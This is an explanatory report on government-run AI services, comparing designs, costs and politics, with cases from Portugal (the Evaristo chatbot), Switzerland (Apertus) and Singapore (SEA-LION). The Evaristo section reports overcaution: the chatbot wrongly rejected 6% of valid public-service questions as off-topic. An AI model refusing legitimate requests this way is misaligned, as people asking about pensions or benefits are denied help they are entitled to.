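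Many public fibre networks have lost money. Provo, Utah, borrowed about $39 million to build one and sold it to Google for $1 in 2013, leaving residents to repay the debt. *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (2017), by Christopher Yoo and Timothy Pfenninger, examined the accounts of 20 networks over five years. Eleven spent more cash than they took in, and only two were on course to repay their costs within the network's expected life. These accounts leave out any money that private companies' customers saved because the public network existed, so a loss doesn't prove that the city as a whole was worse off. But a public AI service would have much less time to recover its costs, because chips age faster than fibre.

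### Four designs and what each still depends on

| Design | What the public controls | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing capacity | Data centres | Foreign chips, electricity, and usually someone else's models |
| Publicly trained model | The model and its training data | Foreign chips, and scarce staff to train its successors |
| Public service on open-weight models | The running service | Foreign chips, and companies that keep releasing open models |
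| Emergency reserve | A standby copy of the service | Foreign chips, and up-to-date copies of data and prompts |

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is a good example of public computing capacity. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the centre runs AI on its own machines, including dedicated chips at a data centre in Bologna. But the leading private companies that turn climate data into advice for banks or cities use Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. If one of those clouds failed, the forecasts would continue, but much of the advice would stop.

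All four designs need advanced chips, which nearly every country has to import. An export ban could stop a government from buying more, but the chips it already had would keep working until they broke. Lu and colleagues cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions while training a model on 16,000 chips for 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused more than half of them. At that rate, a public service with ten chips would have about one such fault a year. It could run for a long time on a few spares, unlike a laboratory that trains large models.

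A reserve affects bargaining differently from the other designs. If the agency may use the reserve only when private supply stops, the agency can't threaten to switch to it over price, so the provider can keep charging $26 million. The reserve does protect the agency if the provider threatens to withdraw the service, provided that staff have practised using it.

### The American proposals and their critics

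In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to build data centres, train models on its own cloud, organise public data for AI and hire many more specialists, while regulating private companies as utilities. They argue that contractors would have to keep prices down and deliver on time if officials could do the work themselves. They think this would help even if only the government could use the public system. In-house experts could also judge suppliers' bids, which would make it harder for a provider to profit when an agency overestimates its switching costs.

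A white paper by the Public AI Network (2024) is more ambitious. It calls for public AI that is available to everyone, free or at cost, and under the public's ultimate control, with lasting funding and protection against private takeover. It argues that regulation can slow AI companies down but doesn't let citizens decide how the technology develops. The narrower version, which gives public bodies another provider to turn to, is enough to give a benefits agency bargaining power. The wider version would also help people whose hospital or school hasn't bought any AI services.

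The columnist Ezra Klein complained in *We Must Shape AI's Future for Society, Not Just Prevent Its Harms* (May 2026) that policymakers had concentrated on preventing harm. According to *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of his column, he called for a publicly controlled model nearly as good as the best private ones and subsidised computing for universities and public agencies. He also wanted the government to guarantee a market for AI that solves public problems, use AI to guide citizens through its services, and pay for new public datasets. He cited the Protein Data Bank as a precedent for these datasets. This publicly funded collection of protein structures made later AI breakthroughs in biology possible.

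A week later, Jeremy Nighohossian's *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) replied that a government model "would be obsolete before it was finished". Nighohossian, an economist, argued that the government would have to compete with the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers, and that politicians would fight over where to put the data centres. He cited the disastrous launch of HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the same launch as a failure of outsourcing, since contractors built the site. The launch fits both arguments, because the government had too few experts to notice that the contractors were failing.

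In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, gives a more technical reply to Sitaraman and Pascal. He points out that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) already supply national computing through partnerships with industry, and that much of the software private AI companies use is open source. In his notes on the proposal, he mocks its hope of "more affordable mission-driven staff", saying the government would have to pay some specialists more than the president to compete with the AI companies. He also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget, and how public ownership would remove the dependence on TSMC's chip factories.

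Lockwood's objections are strongest against a public frontier model. The Department of Energy requested $455 million for its proposed AI programme for 2025, while Anthropic alone has payments of about 150 times that amount due within a year. His objections are weaker against public computing capacity. The partnerships he admires include laboratories such as Oak Ridge, which the government owns and a contractor runs, so a public option could use the same arrangement.

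The furthest the United States has got towards a public option is the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led programme that began as a pilot in January 2024. By the summer of 2025 it had given more than 400 research teams access to computing, data or models. Sitaraman and Pascal object that it isn't truly public, because it relies on AI companies to contribute much of the computing. In 2025 the NSF invited bids to set up a permanent operations centre, with up to $35 million over five years. But the programme serves researchers and teachers, so a hospital that lost its AI provider couldn't switch to it for writing discharge letters.

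### A Portuguese chatbot on ten chips

Most essential services don't need to train a model, and an experiment in Portugal suggests that some of them would need little hardware. Since January 2025, the government's website, gov.pt, has had a chatbot, supplied by a large technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services, from passports to pensions. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a competitor they built, Evaristo, which runs on their own machines.

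Evaristo first searches the government's web pages by keyword and by meaning, then checks whether the question is about public services at all. If so, it gives up to three relevant pages to an open-weight model, which writes the answer. The best version used Gervásio 70B, an adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.3 for European Portuguese. (The 70B means 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.)

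The researchers wrote 146 questions and had Google's Gemini reword each one at greater length, as a member of the public might. Most had an answer on the website. The rest tested whether the chatbots would recognise a question outside their subject, such as how to get a refund for a tarot reading. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 5 by how closely it matched the right one.

| System | Short questions | Longer questions |
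|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| The government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

Evaristo and the commercial chatbot had similar scores, too close to say which is better. The scoring may have favoured Evaristo, because Llama 3.3 marked the answers and Evaristo's own model is derived from it. Search and model size both mattered a great deal. The 8-billion-parameter model did badly even when it was given the right pages.

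Evaristo was a little too cautious. It wrongly rejected 6% of the valid questions as outside its subject, and someone who gets that reply when asking about a pension may give up. On a separate set of 61 questions that a government chatbot shouldn't answer, such as requests for dirty jokes, Evaristo refused 60 and the commercial chatbot refused all 61.

The system ran on ten Nvidia L40 chips. With 100 people using it at once, half got an answer of about 75 words within 23 seconds, and 95% within 30. With 500 people, half waited at least a minute. Branco and colleagues don't give a cost in money. At roughly $8,000 each, the chips would cost about $80,000, not including servers, electricity and engineers.

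The result doesn't directly apply to the hypothetical benefits office, because Evaristo answers questions from public web pages and makes no decisions about people. The researchers also limited the model to 10,000 tokens at a time to save memory, and thirty pages of doctors' letters would take about 15,000. An office could buy more memory or summarise the letters in parts, but it would have to test the results on real claims.

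### Apertus and SEA-LION

Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus, say that the new Alps supercomputer prompted the project by giving the country about 11,000 suitable chips. The team also wanted to show that a developer could respect data owners' wishes and publish everything, including the training data.

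Training the larger version on about 15 trillion tokens took about two months on 4,096 chips, or around 6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a common assumption for this kind of chip, the final run would have cost $12 million. Developing a model usually takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, which suggests a total computing cost of $14 million to $48 million, before salaries.

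Apertus is a respectable model, though not a leading one. Its developers reported an average of 67.5% on six standard language tests, almost the same as the 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was more than a year older. Sanders and Schneier, who admire the project, accept that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Read calls it "not much of an option" for the same reason. Lockwood had doubted that a government supercomputer could complete a really large training run. Apertus partly answers his doubt, although he had in mind a model more than ten times the size.

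The model's use is harder to establish than its size. Anyone can download it or try it on a public website, and the telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses. Switzerland doesn't require public bodies to use it, and many continue to use commercial models. Downloads and website visits wouldn't show whether any hospital or benefits office could use it as a backup.

Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project also began by training models from scratch. It trained two small ones in 2023, partly because the licence for Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. When better open models appeared under looser licences, the team adapted those to South-East Asian languages instead. Adapting one 70-billion-parameter model took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth of what Apertus needed. Users then told the team that smaller models suited them better because they were cheaper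 to run, and the next version had 27 billion parameters.

The saving was possible because Meta had already used millions of chip-hours to train the original. A government that adapts open models cannot make Meta or a Chinese developer release a better one.

### When to buy, adapt or build

Lu and colleagues argue that governments should make this choice separately for each use.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Example |
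|---|---|---|
| Rent a commercial model | The task isn't sensitive and existing models know the language well | Australia's 12-month contract with OpenAI |
| Rent a model but keep control of the data and where it runs | The files are sensitive and the task needs a strong model | A Singapore agency that analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter |
| Adapt an open model | Local language or law matters, and use is steady | SEA-LION since its second version |
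| Train from scratch | The country already has the computers, data and experienced staff | Apertus |

A government could buy AI services now while running small training projects, so that the country has people who know how to build a model if it needs one later. It could also decide in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a price increase or a much better open model.

A system that a government builds itself can still fail. Lu and colleagues give the example of New York City's chatbot, which cost more than $600,000 and was shut down after giving unreliable advice. They describe it as internally developed, but it ran on Microsoft's AI service, so the city took on a builder's responsibilities while still depending on a supplier.

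A public model that trails the frontier by a year is good enough for many essential tasks, as long as people check the cases that matter. These tasks include summarising doctors' letters, answering questions from official web pages, drafting notes after an appointment, and sorting replies to a public consultation.

Public bodies will probably have to keep buying leading models for tasks where an opponent may have the newest model, such as defending a power company against hackers. A benefits office may face the same problem if people use the latest AI to forge medical letters. Public bodies should expect less bargaining power for this work than for other tasks.

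An AI tutor for primary-school arithmetic can run on an old model, but a hospital that uses AI to help diagnose rare diseases could harm patients by choosing a weaker one. The hospital should compare the weaker model with a stronger one on its own past cases, because a gap on a general test may disappear or widen in the hospital's work.

### When the state is the supplier

A public service can also fail for political reasons. The US government shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, about six times as long as the one-week test of dependence. Lockwood notes that his pay continued through such a shutdown only because he worked for a contractor. Chattanooga's network is less exposed because its subscribers fund it. A public AI service could similarly charge hospitals and agencies for what they use, but it would need enough of them to sign up.

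A government that runs a model can also influence what the model tells people. Nighohossian worries that each administration would adjust which newspapers the model trusts, and points to how much influence President Trump has had across the government. Lu and colleagues list nearly the same power as an advantage, because a country that owns its model can make sure it treats history and national identity in line with local norms. Whether that is reassuring depends on who decides the norms. Cominassi and Bani argue in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* that public funding doesn't settle this question, and that voters should decide. Publishing the training data and instructions, as the Apertus team set out to do, at least lets outsiders look for political changes.

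Privacy may be the more serious problem. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Lockwood reasonably asks why private AI shouldn't have the same rules. But a state, unlike a company, can use the records to stop someone's benefits or arrest them. If one public system served the hospital, the school, the benefits office and the police, officials could search in one place for everything a person had told any of them. There would also be no separate company to refuse the government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

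Open-weight models offer a partial solution. The government could pay to adapt and test a model, then let each hospital and agency run its own copy and keep its own records. This would cost more than one central system because each organisation would need hardware and staff to maintain it, and small councils would probably have to share. Benefit claimants would also have no more choice than before, since the benefits office would still pick the model that reads their letters.
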